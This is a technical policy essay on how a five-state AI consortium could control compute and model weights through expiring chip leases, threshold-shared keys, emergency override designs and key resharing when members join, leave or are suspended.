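A lease could also cover every large AI chip in the world at once. In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2025) suggested this as a fallback if making people legally liable for AI's harms was not enough. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed once a week. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

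The same signatures would work on every device, so the three bodies could not license one machine without licensing all of them. This would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army, and Buterin considers armies one of the most likely sources of an AI catastrophe. The scheme would only provide extra time, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years.

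Requiring all three signatures would make the system fragile. If each body independently failed to sign one week in 20 and nobody retried, the world's AI chips would stop about seven times a year. The all-or-nothing rule also suits a global emergency better than a joint project. If B and C wanted to stop one training run, they would have to stop the hospitals' models as well, so the consortium needs a separate lease for each job.

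### What exists in late 2026

No publicly known AI chip stops working when several governments fail to renew its licence. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. Petrie also cites the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, and thinks licensing would probably be simpler than those limits because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari warns that its counters are meant for debugging and that firmware can access them. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

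American export licences are legal documents that the chips don't check, so the chips keep working even if a buyer breaks the conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) sets out the conditions for selling China a class of chips just below the frontier. Sellers have to identify the eventual users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

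The draft US Chip Security Act wouldn't change this. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft avoids any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and leaves throttling to a later study. It also prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for software that checks where chips are, stresses that this software couldn't slow or disable them. Even a government that worries about smuggling is therefore reluctant to require an off-switch, partly because buyers would fear it. A consortium that wants leases will probably have to pay for the hardware itself.

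### Rules that expire too

The members will sometimes need to change the software that enforces the leases, and a state could gain by keeping an old version with weaker rules. Aarne and Petrie would make each version expire, perhaps after three months, and chips would then stop unless they had a newer one. A small group of approvers, probably major states, would all have to sign each new version. If they couldn't agree on one, a majority could extend the current version. The earliest versions might last only a month, so that programmers could fix mistakes quickly.

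Expiry limits two ways a state could evade strict new rules. The first is rollback, in which a state installs the new version, proves to the others that it has done so, and then returns to the old one. Chips can prevent rollback by rejecting any version older than the one they have. But a state might then try the second, which is to delay installing the new version until its rivals are bound by it. In either case, chips still running the old version stop when it expires.

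Majority extension also protects against an approver that secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules. If every renewal needed that approver's signature, it could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept working. With majority extension, the other approvers can keep their chips running, though they would still be at a disadvantage because the rules would bind only them.

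Extensions also make secret double-signing possible. All the approvers could sign a stricter version in public, after which some of them secretly sign an extension of the old one for their own data centres. Chips running the old version would have no way of detecting that a new one existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies, each with a gap:

- **Require more signatures for an extension.** This makes a secret deal harder, but a larger group can then be held hostage by fewer members. With three approvers and a two-signature rule, two could still make demands of the third.
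- **Have chips report which version they run.** A state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre.
- **Keep each approver's key in a tamper-resistant processor.** The processor would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has yet worked out the details.

The consortium is more exposed to double-signing than a group in which everyone must approve a change. A, B and E could sign new rules while A, C and D sign an extension of the old ones, each with 70 votes. Only A would have signed both. C and D might have acted honestly if A had told them that the talks on the new rules had failed. Every member should therefore check the shared log and ask all the others directly before signing an extension.

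A bare majority would be a risky threshold for extending old rules, since A and C have 55 votes and could do it by themselves. Keeping the 67-vote threshold for extensions prevents this but leaves A able to veto them.

Chips whose approval expires could switch to a restricted baseline mode instead of stopping, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. This mode might permit any calculation on a small group of chips with a slow network, plus specific jobs the approvers had permanently allowed, such as running a model they had confirmed to be safe. States might then accept rules they couldn't veto, because they would lose less if outvoted. Aarne and Petrie think this mode would be very hard to build into early versions. The consortium would also have to exclude the project's own weights from it, because A may need only a small group of chips to run them.

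### How long a lease should last

A 90-day training run on weekly leases needs 13 approvals, counting the first. If the members withdraw consent, A can continue for at most seven days. But if each member is unreachable 5% of the time, the five-member rule can be met only 94.5% of the time. With one attempt at each approval, the chance that all 13 succeed is 0.945¹³, or about 48%.

| Length of lease | Approvals in 90 days | Longest run after consent ends | Chance of no lapse with one attempt each |
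|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 1 day | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 13 | 7 days | 48% |
| 14 days | 7 | 14 days | 67% |
| 30 days | 3 | 30 days | 84% |
| 90 days | 1 | 90 days | 94.5% |

The members can keep weekly leases and have far fewer lapses if they start each renewal early. Suppose they allow three days and try once a day. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting through the whole run without a lapse would rise to 99.8%. But a ministry that nobody can reach on Monday is likely to be unreachable on Tuesday too. If half of the failures outlast the three days, the chance is about 70%. Petrie recommends satellite links and couriers as backups, which would help if a network failed but not if a government fell.

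Early renewal also gives A more time. If B signs the next lease three days before the current one ends and changes its mind an hour later, A has almost ten days left. To keep the limit at seven days, the members would need four-day leases with the same three-day window, which would require 23 approvals instead of 13.

The governments needn't hold a cabinet meeting for each of the 23 approvals. They could hold full votes at agreed milestones and treat the renewals in between as routine. B's security module might sign these automatically unless B's government told it to stop. B would then have to act to withdraw consent, but only inside its own territory, where A can't cut the cable. An official should still have to confirm the arrangement every few weeks. Otherwise, the module could keep approving a run after a coup had removed everyone supposed to supervise it.

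Renewals also give the members a regular chance to demand evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips receive new licences only after auditors have seen proof that earlier use followed the rules.

Some designers would make renewal easier than the first approval. In Chandra and colleagues' scheme for AI agents, an agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, which prevents it from switching on and off when opinion is evenly divided. In the consortium, a lower threshold for renewal would weaken the protection that leases are meant to give. If 51 votes were enough to renew, A and C could continue a run that B, D and E had come to consider dangerous.

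A lease of any length protects the members least at the end of a run. If B and C change their minds just after signing the thirteenth lease, A has time to finish training before it expires. The finished weights would still be encrypted, but it would be too late to prevent the model from being created. The members could switch to daily leases for the last two weeks, when the partly trained model is most valuable and an interruption costs little compared with the run so far.

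### Clocks and old licences

A seven-day allowance can last longer than seven days, because Petrie's security blocks count operations and an idle chip uses none of its allowance. A could run a tenth of its chips until their allowance was gone, leaving the rest switched on but idle, then move on to the next tenth. That would keep a model answering users for 70 days at a tenth of its normal capacity. It wouldn't help A much with training, because the total amount of computation stays the same.

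Clock cycles track time more closely, but A can make them last longer by running the chips slowly. A deployment lease should therefore have an end date as well as a limit on work.

An end date requires a clock that A can't turn back. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their extra processor. The processor should get the time from a source other than A's servers. For example, it could send the members a random number, wait for a signed reply with the date, and reject any reply that took too long. A can delay a reply but can't forge one. After a power cut, the processor should treat its lease as expired until the members confirm the date.

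Buterin's scheme depends even more on a clock or a counter. The same signature has to work on every device, so it can't be tied to a random number from one particular chip. Without a clock or counter, a chip would accept last week's signature again.

Reusing an old licence is called a replay attack. In Petrie's hardware design, each licence must match a new random number, so an old one fails. The firmware design uses serial numbers, and a chip rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than the last one it used. A must not be able to reset that record, so Petrie would store it in microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses, which would force the members to issue fewer, longer licences. A new chip with 2,000 fuses could record a licence a day for five years.

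A might also hoard licences while its partners are content and use them after the partners object. Petrie would require a chip to prove that it had used its earlier licences before it could receive more. The members could also make each random number expire after an hour, so that A couldn't request a licence in March and install it in May.

In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. Machines in a large data centre fail and restart all the time, so their chips will need replacement licences. The members' servers could issue these automatically under the current week's lease, without asking an official. The servers should count each chip's requests, because a chip that requests 20 licences in a week may be broken, or A may be testing ways to attack it.

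### When a lease runs out

A chip that stops in the middle of a calculation loses the work done since the last checkpoint. The enforcement software should therefore save an encrypted checkpoint shortly before the lease expires, erase the readable weights from the chips, and only then freeze the run. If the readable weights stayed in memory, A's technicians would have unlimited time to extract them from the frozen machines. After a renewal, the run could continue from the checkpoint. A two-day lapse would delay the run by about two days, which the project can withstand.

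A hospital or a power grid may not be able to wait two days. The members could give such users longer leases, but a dangerous model could then also run for longer. A would also have a reason to describe ordinary work as hospital work, and the chips couldn't detect the false label.

Aarne and Petrie suggest separating research chips from deployment chips and applying the veto only to research. If the rules for the deployment chips expired, those chips could keep running approved models but could not develop new ones. It would be safer for the consortium to fall back on an older, weaker model that all five members had agreed to leave running permanently. When the lease on the new model lapsed, the hospital's service would get worse but wouldn't disappear. The members should choose the older model as carefully as if they were giving it to A, since they could never switch it off.

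Hospitals and grid operators should also practise working without any model, as they already prepare for power cuts and computer failures. If they can't work without one, B and C will find it almost impossible to let a lease lapse, even if the treaty allows it.

A lease can stop only the chips that check it. Aarne and Petrie expect that when restricted chips first appear, almost all of the world's computing power will still be unrestricted. If A's engineers had copied the readable weights to older, unrestricted machines, A could let the lease expire, show inspectors a hall full of stopped chips and keep using the model elsewhere.

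## Prepare for lost keys, refused consent and emergencies

If no valid signature arrives before a lease runs out, the chips stop. The missing signature doesn't show whether a member has lost its key share, can't be reached or has refused. The members need to know which, because they have to replace a lost share, find another way to contact a silent government, or negotiate with one that refuses.

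Two routines would provide most of the evidence on whether a member has lost its key share or is refusing consent. Each week, every member's security module would use its key share on a harmless test message, in a format that no chip would accept as an order. A member that opposes a request would sign a refusal with a separate key.

| What happened | Weekly test | Reply to the request | What the others should do |
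|---|---|---|---|
| Share lost | Fails | Signed report of the loss | Assume a thief has the share and replace it |
| Member out of reach | No answer | None | Try satellite links and couriers |
| Member refuses | Works | Signed refusal | Negotiate or change the request |

Governments can lie about which of these has happened. B might claim to have lost its share because it doesn't want to oppose A openly, and D might stay silent for the same reason. These lies do little damage under the 67-vote rule, which treats all three cases as a lack of consent.

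### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers, held an online election for directors and officers. Three trustees each held a key, and decrypting the result required all three keys. The IACR chose this rule so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes, according to the announcement quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025).

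After a month of voting, nobody could decrypt the result because one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his key. According to heise online's *WTF*, the election page showed which trustees had supplied their keys, so anyone could see that Yung's was missing. The reason became public only when the IACR explained it.

The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election*. This time any two of the three keys were enough, and the trustees had to follow a set procedure for managing the keys. Yung resigned as a trustee.

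The new threshold allows two trustees to collude, which the old one was meant to prevent, but it makes an accident much less likely to ruin an election. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key (an illustrative figure), the old rule fails 5.9% of the time and the new one 0.12%. The IACR could recover from its mistake by asking people to vote again, but the consortium would have to repeat a training run that had taken months if it lost its keys.

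### Money frozen with every key intact

A group can also be locked out without losing any keys. In 2017, hundreds of digital wallets made by Parity Technologies held ether and required signatures from several owners. The wallets all depended on one shared piece of code, and Parity had never run the set-up step that would have given this code an owner. On 6 November, a user known as devops199 ran that step, became the code's owner and deleted it, which locked the wallets' owners out of their ether.

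This froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, according to Parity's account, quoted by Sophos. Fortune (2017) reported early estimates of its value ranging from $150 million to $280 million. The owners still had their keys, but the wallets could no longer move the money. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* recounts that someone had recommended running the missing step in August. Parity had left the change for a later update. Releasing the money would have required a change to Ethereum itself, which its users never agreed to.

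The consortium could similarly lose its model even if all 13 key shares are safe. Decryption also requires the encrypted weights, the software, working security modules and the small file containing the encrypted symmetric key. That file is easy to overlook, but it is short enough to print on a sheet of paper. Every member should keep copies of all of these, and no single person should be able to delete a component that everyone needs.

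### What each lost share would do

The next table again assumes that each remaining member is independently unreachable 5% of the time.

| Share lost | Smallest groups that can still use the key | Members that can block alone | Days a year without a usable key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD | A | 20 |
| E's | ABC, ABD, ACD | A | 21 |
| D's | ABC, ABE | A and B | 36 |
| C's | ABD, ABE | A and B | 36 |
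| B's | ACD | A, C and D | 52 |
| A's | None | – | All |

Losing E's share changes little. Losing C's or D's share gives B a veto that nobody negotiated. Losing B's share makes E's useless, because the only remaining group doesn't include E. The votes stay the same, so A, B and E could still win a motion with 70 votes but would be unable to carry it out.

Losing a second share would lock everyone out in six of the ten possible cases: the four pairs that include A's share, B's with C's, and B's with D's. The members can replace a lost share only while a sufficient group remains, so they need to act quickly. But if C has lost its share, B has a reason to delay, because the replacement would end B's new veto. The treaty should therefore require every member to help replace a lost share by a fixed date.

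### Backups and the thieves they attract

A's share is the most important to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored copy has a 2% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and that these events are independent.

| How A stores its share | Chance of losing it | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 1% |
| Two copies in different places | 0.04% | 2% |
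| Three copies in different places | 0.0008% | 3% |
| Three pieces, any two of which are enough | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Each extra copy of the share makes an accident less serious but gives thieves another place to steal it from. Splitting the share reduces both risks compared with keeping a single copy, because a thief has to rob two places to get it and A loses it only after two accidents.

Leaving a copy of a key share with another member changes who can unlock the weights. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of how election trustees handle keys, describes three trustees sitting around a table, each of whom gives a copy of a key to the person on the left. The count officially needs all three keys, but any two trustees now hold the full set between them. In the consortium, if B left a copy of its share with E, A and E could unlock the weights with only 50 votes.

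Escrow avoids this by leaving the backup with an outsider, such as a neutral state, which promises to release it only under agreed conditions. But a neutral state with a full copy of A's share could unlock the weights with B and C, so A's veto would depend on that state's honesty and security. A could instead split the backup into two random numbers that add up to its share and deposit only one, which would reveal nothing about the share if stolen.

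That protects A against accidents but doesn't protect the other members against A, which could destroy both its share and its half of the backup. B, C, D and E would prefer an escrow that works without A's help, but A would see that as the end of its veto. A possible compromise is to give half of the backup to each of two neutral states, which would have to wait 90 days after a public request before releasing it. A could cancel the request during the wait. This would cover the collapse of A's government, though A would have to trust both states not to release their halves early.

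The project's managers may also want copies of the keys. Benaloh and colleagues point out that if a volunteer in an election loses a key and the count fails, people will probably blame the organisers more than the volunteer. The organisers therefore have a strong incentive to obtain copies of every key, even if they have no wish to read anyone's vote.

A 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, shows how convenience can undermine a split key. The election administrator controlled the safes that held the trustees' devices, but each device required its trustee's fingerprint. Staff also exported the keys to thumb drives in case a device failed, and stored the drives in the same safe, even though the system could already tolerate the loss of some keys. Managers in A's data centre would have similar reasons to collect spare shares, so the treaty should ban central copies and make each member bear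 the consequences of losing its own share.

Members also have to practise using their backups. Google once needed a smart card to restart an internal password manager, but at one office the card was in a safe whose combination was stored in that password manager.

### What should stop when consent is missing

*Reliability, Security, and AI Risk* explains that electronic locks often open in a power cut so that people can leave the building, but that a burglar could then get in by cutting the power. If burglary is the main worry, the door should stay locked. The consortium needs both kinds of default, depending on the activity.

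| Activity | What happens without consent |
|---|---|
| Training | The machines save an encrypted checkpoint and stop |
| Decrypting, copying or fine-tuning the weights | It doesn't start |
| Answering hospitals and grid operators | The service switches to the older model that all members have approved |
| Cooling, cameras, logs and tamper sensors | They continue |
| Repairing a flaw in the enforcement software | The affected machines stop until enough members approve the repair |
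| Deleting the last encrypted copies of the weights | It doesn't start |

Somebody may exploit a security flaw before it is repaired, but an urgent repair is also a good opportunity to add a backdoor. Stopping the affected machines gives reviewers time to read the new code. Deleting a dangerous model should need as many votes as decryption, even when deletion looks like the safest response, because nobody can reverse it.

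### The price of a signature

A alone can block any action, as can B and C, B and D, or C, D and E acting together. Any of these groups could withhold consent for reasons other than safety. Suppose idle chips cost the project $10 million a day. B and C could refuse to renew a weekly lease unless the project built a $50 million research centre in their territory. Building the centre would cost less than leaving the chips idle for a week, which would cost $70 million, and B and C could make another demand when the next lease was due.

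Aarne and Petrie point out that some people might welcome this leverage if it secured a fairer distribution of benefits or greater safety. The consortium can't remove the leverage without also removing the protection, because both depend on a member's ability to refuse. Charging the refusing members for idle time would discourage extortion, but it would also discourage B from stopping a run it considered dangerous.

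It would be better to settle the division of costs and benefits before training starts, and to require the refusing members to give written reasons that reviewers from all five states can examine. B and C could still invent a safety concern, but they would find it harder to justify one that disappeared once they were paid.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when there is no agreement. Aarne and Petrie observe that if every government must approve a new restriction, the government most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. The consortium instead requires consent to act, so its more cautious members set the limit if they have enough votes to block.

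Some members may find it hard to refuse a request. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, that an engineer may feel unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest that a separate team check some approvals afterwards. E's officials might feel similar pressure if their country depended on A for trade or defence. An outside review could at least show whether E had ever refused a request.

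### Breaking the glass

Large computing firms also need a way to override their own access controls. Google's engineers call it "breakglass", after fire alarms behind a pane of glass, and it bypasses the normal permission system completely. Barrett and colleagues would let only the team that keeps the service running use it and, for some systems, only from rooms with extra physical security. Other staff should monitor every use, and the team should test the mechanism regularly. Google still lists audited emergency access among the ways its staff can maintain live services.

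The chapter's main example is a faulty update that makes the permission system wrongly deny access to many people, so engineers have to get in to repair it. The example supports giving the consortium an emergency route for when its security modules fail, but not for when B has refused consent. If A bypassed the locks after a refusal, it would be overruling a decision that the system had carried out correctly.

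Google's experience also supports keeping emergency powers narrow. If an engineer opens a general-purpose session on a machine, the log may record the session without clearly showing what the engineer did. Barrett and colleagues suggest limiting such sessions to the relevant machines, cutting the engineer's computer off from the internet, and having a colleague approve each command. The consortium could go further and accept an emergency order only if it covers one specific job.

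### Designs for an emergency override

The power to stop a job is the least dangerous emergency power. Any member could have the right to pause a job for two days, using a separate key that can't approve anything. To prevent abuse, each member could be limited to two pauses a year, so the total delay would be at most 20 days even if all five members used both. A could keep a pause order from reaching the machines, but the lease would still run out.

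A delayed override would let a smaller group act after a waiting period unless others objected. For example, A and C, with 55 votes, could announce that they would start a job in three days, and members with 30 votes could cancel it. But if A cut off B, D and E, their objections would never arrive, and the chips would run the job. A delay is safer when the waiting period is run outside the territory of the state that would benefit. This is the case when neutral states hold a backup of A's share, since B and C couldn't easily stop A from contacting them.

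Sealed keys rely on people being able to see when they have been used. Oracle's *OCI Breakglass Part Five* describes an emergency key that three people must use together. One has the password to the store that holds the encrypted key, another has the password that decrypts it, and the third manages the computer. After each use, they create a new key. A company can then investigate who used the old one and why.

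A sealed decryption key in A's data centre would be much riskier, because a broken seal could reveal that A had taken the key but couldn't undo the theft of the weights. The members could instead seal a job order, approved in advance with at least 67 votes. The chips would accept it only once, for a named model on named machines, after recording its use in the shared log. Opening the envelope would let A run that job without giving it the decryption key.

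Every emergency power should also expire automatically, perhaps after 24 hours, and renewing it should require the normal 67 votes. If the chips recorded each use by blowing a permanent fuse, nobody could quietly raise the limit on uses. Since expiry doesn't undo any copying of the weights, an emergency job must run inside the same protected chips as any other job, with only the approval rule relaxed.

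### Running the model against a cyberattack

Suppose an attack shuts down hospitals in A and D on a Saturday night. The project's newest model could probably find out how the attackers got in, but the members have never approved it for this work. The attack has also cut off B and C. A, D and E want to run the model, and they have 65 votes.

The case for an override is strong here. People could die during a delay, B and C might well agree if anyone could reach them, and the attack that makes the model necessary also prevents them from voting. Banning overrides could also weaken the locks by giving A's engineers another reason to hide a readable copy of the weights, much as Strategic Air Command is said to have set its missile codes to zeros.

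But large governments face cyberattacks all the time, so A could nearly always cite one. If A could also decide whether the attack was serious enough, it would have little reason to seek the other members' votes. An enemy might also stage an attack to get the model running under weaker supervision.

Barrett and colleagues warn that without careful auditing, breakglass use can become "an everyday occurrence" and auditors can end up approving it without scrutiny. To prevent this, some Google teams review the past week's breakglass uses together. If people keep using breakglass for one task, the team knows it should build a safer normal procedure for that task. Google can also discipline an employee who misuses breakglass, whereas B has no authority to discipline A.

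These objections rule out an override that A can use alone, but the members can get most of its benefit in other ways. Before any attack, they could approve a defensive service that runs on a fixed set of machines and is available to all five states. They could also keep officials on duty day and night. If each member could respond within an hour 99% of the time, and failures were independent, the consortium could meet its normal rule within an hour 99% of the time. A large cyberattack would make failures more likely to happen together, so duty officers would need satellite links, and some members might keep a second officer and security module at an embassy in a neutral state.

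If the members still want an override, they could create a separate emergency key that A and any two other members can use. This adds only two groups to the consortium's normal list: A, C and E, and A, D and E. A, D and E could then respond to the attack on the hospitals despite being two votes short under the normal rules. However, B and C, or B and D, could no longer block an emergency job together. B would lose the most influence, and would probably agree only if the power lasted for a day and lapsed after one use until members with 67 votes restored it.

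The emergency key should also not work if B or C has signed a refusal of the request, since the override is meant for members that nobody can reach. A could hide the refusal from the chips, but the member that refused would still have a dated copy to show the others.

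## Change the key-holders when states join, leave or are suspended

An emergency key helps when a member is unreachable for a day. But over the years, states will join and leave the project, and thieves will have time to steal key shares one by one. In both cases, the members can issue new shares of the same key without assembling it.

### New shares for the same key

In the small example, B, C and D hold the shares 16, 4 and 9, which lie on the line 11 + 5x modulo 17. Any two holders can recover the secret, 11. To renew the shares, the holders add a line whose secret is zero, such as 3x. This adds 3, 6 and 9 to the old shares, so the new shares are 2, 10 and 1 modulo 17.

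B and C can still recover the secret from their new shares, 2 and 10, because 2 × 2 − 10 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. But a thief who stole B's old share, 16, and C's new one would get 2 × 16 − 10 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17 instead of 11.

A holder who chose the 3x alone could convert any stolen old share into a new one. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) therefore has every holder contribute a random line. B might draw x, C 9x and D 10x, which add up to 20x, or 3x modulo 17. As in key generation, C also publishes its slope in disguise, as 8⁹, or 76 modulo 103. When D receives the height 10 from C, it checks that 8¹⁰ and 76³ are both 93. The two would differ if C's line had a nonzero secret, and adding such a line would change the key.

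Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. With weekly renewal, a thief has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough places. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies the same method to a quantum-resistant signature key.

The holders can also restore a lost share. If D loses its share, 1, B and C pick a random line that is zero at D's position, such as 4x − 12, and add its values at their own positions to their shares. B's 2 becomes 11 and C's 10 becomes 6, and they send these numbers to D. D extends the line through 11 and 6 to the third position and gets 1, without learning B's or C's real share.

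Herzberg and colleagues assume that nobody can block the holders' messages, but governments can't rely on that. If A, B and E renewed the shares while C and D were cut off, C and D's shares would become useless, which could amount to a secret expulsion without a vote. Each security module should therefore keep its old share until every member has confirmed receiving a new one.

### Pass the key to a different group

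*Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) shows how one group can pass a key to another group with a different rule for which holders must act together. Each old holder splits its share among the new holders, and each new holder combines the pieces it receives into a new share. The method works with Shamir's scheme and with rules built from AND and OR.

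Suppose B and C want to pass the secret to four new holders, any three of whom can use it. As in *Pivot* (2026), the old holders first apply their multipliers, so B's share of 2 becomes 4 and C's share of 10 becomes −10, or 7. These add up to 11. B hides its 4 in the random parabola 4 + x + 2x², C hides its 7 in 7 + 5x + 3x², and each sends every new holder one height on its parabola.

| New holder's position | From B | From C | New share |
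|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The first three holders can recover the secret by computing 3 × 5 − 3 × 9 + 6 = −6, or 11.

D took no part in this, so a departing member can't block the transfer by refusing to help, as long as the others form a sufficient group without it. Some software is less flexible. One signing library requires the new group to include enough old holders to use the key, according to its documentation (Rust Digger's *key generation*).

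A cheating holder could destroy the key during the transfer. If B passed on a 5 instead of a 4, the pieces would still fit together, but they would give the wrong secret, 12, and nobody could open the weights. *Pivot* requires each old holder to prove that it has passed on its true share. The consortium should also have the new holders test their shares against the existing public key before anyone erases an old share.

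Some computer networks already reshare keys while in use. On the Internet Computer, a blockchain network, machines join and leave while each group's public key stays the same, according to the forum thread *What mechanism ensures that a Subnet's public key is fixed?* The independent organisations that run drand, a public source of random numbers, also reshare their key periodically. They used to do this by telephone at odd hours, but drand's *announcing randamu* says version 2.0 will let them take part at different times.

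More advanced schemes can complete a transfer even if some holders cheat. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes one that can hand a key to an entirely different group. The scheme also temporarily raises the number of shares needed, in case an attacker has some from each group. *Dynamic-FROST* (Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues, 2025) combines CHURP with FROST signatures.

The consortium can't use these schemes as they stand. With a threshold of nine, CHURP would need 17 old shares, and there are only 13. The mismatch is unavoidable because CHURP guarantees that a minority can't stop the transfer, while A's veto is meant to let A stop it. The consortium needs a simpler procedure that detects cheating but A can still block.

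### Nobody can prove that an old share is gone

Resharing doesn't disable the old shares. If members keep nine of them, they can still open anything encrypted with the old key.

Desmedt and Jajodia calculate how many holders have to erase their shares so that too few remain to use the key. In the consortium, members must erase five of the 13. A could do this alone, and so could B and C together. B and C can therefore disable the old shares without trusting A, but they have to trust each other.

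Neither side can prove to the other that it has erased its shares. Bartusek and Raizes (2024) explain in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* that such proof is impossible with ordinary digital shares, because anyone who has one can keep a copy. They prove that it is possible in theory if the shares are quantum states, which a holder can destroy in a way that the issuer can check.

A government could at least show that it has wiped a particular device. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. An inspector fills the device's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. The device must answer faster than it could fetch them from another computer, so the data must be in its own memory, where it has replaced almost everything else. But the test can't show whether somebody copied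 the share beforehand.

When a member leaves, the others therefore have to do more than reshare the key:

1. **Create new keys.** The remaining members generate new decryption and signing keys together, as they did at the start.
2. **Re-encrypt the weights.** Protected chips decrypt the weights and encrypt them with a new symmetric key. It isn't enough to put the old symmetric key in a newly encrypted file, because the old shares still open the old file. At one gigabyte a second, re-encrypting two terabytes takes about half an hour, but it needs approval under the old rule.
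3. **Withdraw the old signing key from every chip.** Otherwise, a group with enough old shares could still sign training orders.
4. **Decide what the leaver may already have.** Re-encryption doesn't change copies of the old encrypted file, and a readable copy needs no key at all. The members may have to assume that the leaver can run the old model, and plan their defences accordingly.

NIST's draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) accepts destroying the key as a way to erase encrypted data. This may be the only option for cloud storage, whose users can't reach the disks. B has the same problem with disks in A's data centre. The final version, released in September (NIST, 2025), adds guidance on when externally managed keys may be acceptable for this. The consortium's key is a difficult case because five governments hold shares of it and each has backups.

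Withdrawing a signing key can be the hardest step. Cimatti and colleagues designed their scheme to keep the same public key partly because a new one would mean updating every machine that checks signatures. Petrie's security blocks can't be updated, because their public key is part of the circuit. The designer could build in several public keys and let the chip retire each one by blowing a fuse, but each departure would use up a key.

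### A sixth state joins

Suppose F joins with 10 votes, which makes 110 in total. If the members kept the threshold at 67, B, C, D, E and F would have 70 votes between them, and A would lose its veto. If they raised it to 74, about the same share of the total as before, A would keep its veto, but A, B and E together would no longer reach the threshold, and neither would A, C and D.

One set of points that reproduces the 74-vote rule gives A 8, B 4, C and D 3 each, and E and F 2 each, and requires 15 of the 22 points. The existing members reshare the keys in these proportions, and F checks its shares against the public keys.

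However, the nine old shares of A, B and E would still open every model encrypted before F joined. Cimatti and colleagues point out that lowering a threshold is much easier than raising one, because the members only have to publish an extra share. Raising one depends on members erasing their old shares. So resharing is enough only if every group that could use the key before can still use it afterwards. Under the 74-vote rule, the members should create new keys and re-encrypt the existing models.

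F's new shares would also give it a say over those models. If the founders don't want that, they should keep the old models under a separate key and give F shares only of the keys for new models.

### E is suspended and may return

E has only one key share, but that share completes the group of A, B and E. The simplest way to suspend E is to renew all the shares and split E's new share equally between two neutral states. Using the key still takes nine of the 13 shares, and the groups that can still use it are A with any two of B, C and D.

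Giving E's share to neutral states also protects E's right to come back. If the members removed the share, issuing another would need A's help, so A could turn a six-month suspension into an expulsion by doing nothing. The neutral states should return the share on a fixed date unless the members vote to extend the suspension. They also have to take part in every renewal, or E's stored share would become useless.

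E still has its old share. E could use that share with A and B if they had kept theirs, but not if B and C had really erased their own. If the other members doubt that the shares were erased, they should treat the suspension as a departure and create new keys. E can still receive shares of the new keys when it returns.

### A leaves

Without A, the other four members have eight key shares, one fewer than they need to open their encrypted copies of the weights.

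If A cooperates, it and the others reshare the key among the remaining four members, who have 60 votes. A two-thirds rule would need 40 votes, which any three of them have but no two do. The four then create new keys of their own and re-encrypt the weights in another member's data centre. A keeps its chips, its old encrypted copies and its five old shares, so B and C should erase their old shares before A can buy or steal them.

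If A refuses, the other four can't pass on the key, because Desmedt and Jajodia's method lets only a group that can already use the key do so. They could pass it on only if the members had earlier set a lower threshold for changing key-holders than for running models. That lower threshold would be dangerous for A, because a group that can pass the decryption key to anyone can also pass it to itself.

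The members could limit that danger by creating a fourteenth share at the start and giving half of it to each of two neutral states. With this share, B, C, D and E would have the nine they need. The neutral states would release it only to those four, and only after A had signed a notice of withdrawal. A's veto is fragile because the other four need only one more share, so a thief could end the veto by giving them one of A's five.

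For signing keys, the chips can enforce a lower threshold directly. They would accept a replacement key if members with 60 votes had signed the change with a separate membership key. B, C, D and E could then stop A's chips from accepting orders signed with the old key, unless A had tampered with the chips.

A would probably accept the fourteenth share more readily than the membership key, because only A's own notice could trigger the release. But a host that planned to seize the machines would never give notice, so the fourteenth share helps only with an orderly departure.

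### Who may change the key-holders

Whoever can change the key-holders can eventually control every other decision. Suppose the treaty always required two thirds of the remaining votes:

1. A, B and C have 75 votes and expel E. That leaves 90 votes, of which two thirds is 60.
2. A and B have exactly 60 and expel C and D. That leaves 60 votes, of which two thirds is 40.
3. A has 40 and can now run any model alone.

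Desmedt and Jajodia suggest using their method for a similar database system called dynamic voting, in which the computers still working adjust their votes so that those outside the group can't form a majority. This keeps a database running when machines crash, but in a joint project it would let governments gradually remove their partners without stealing a key or breaking a lock.

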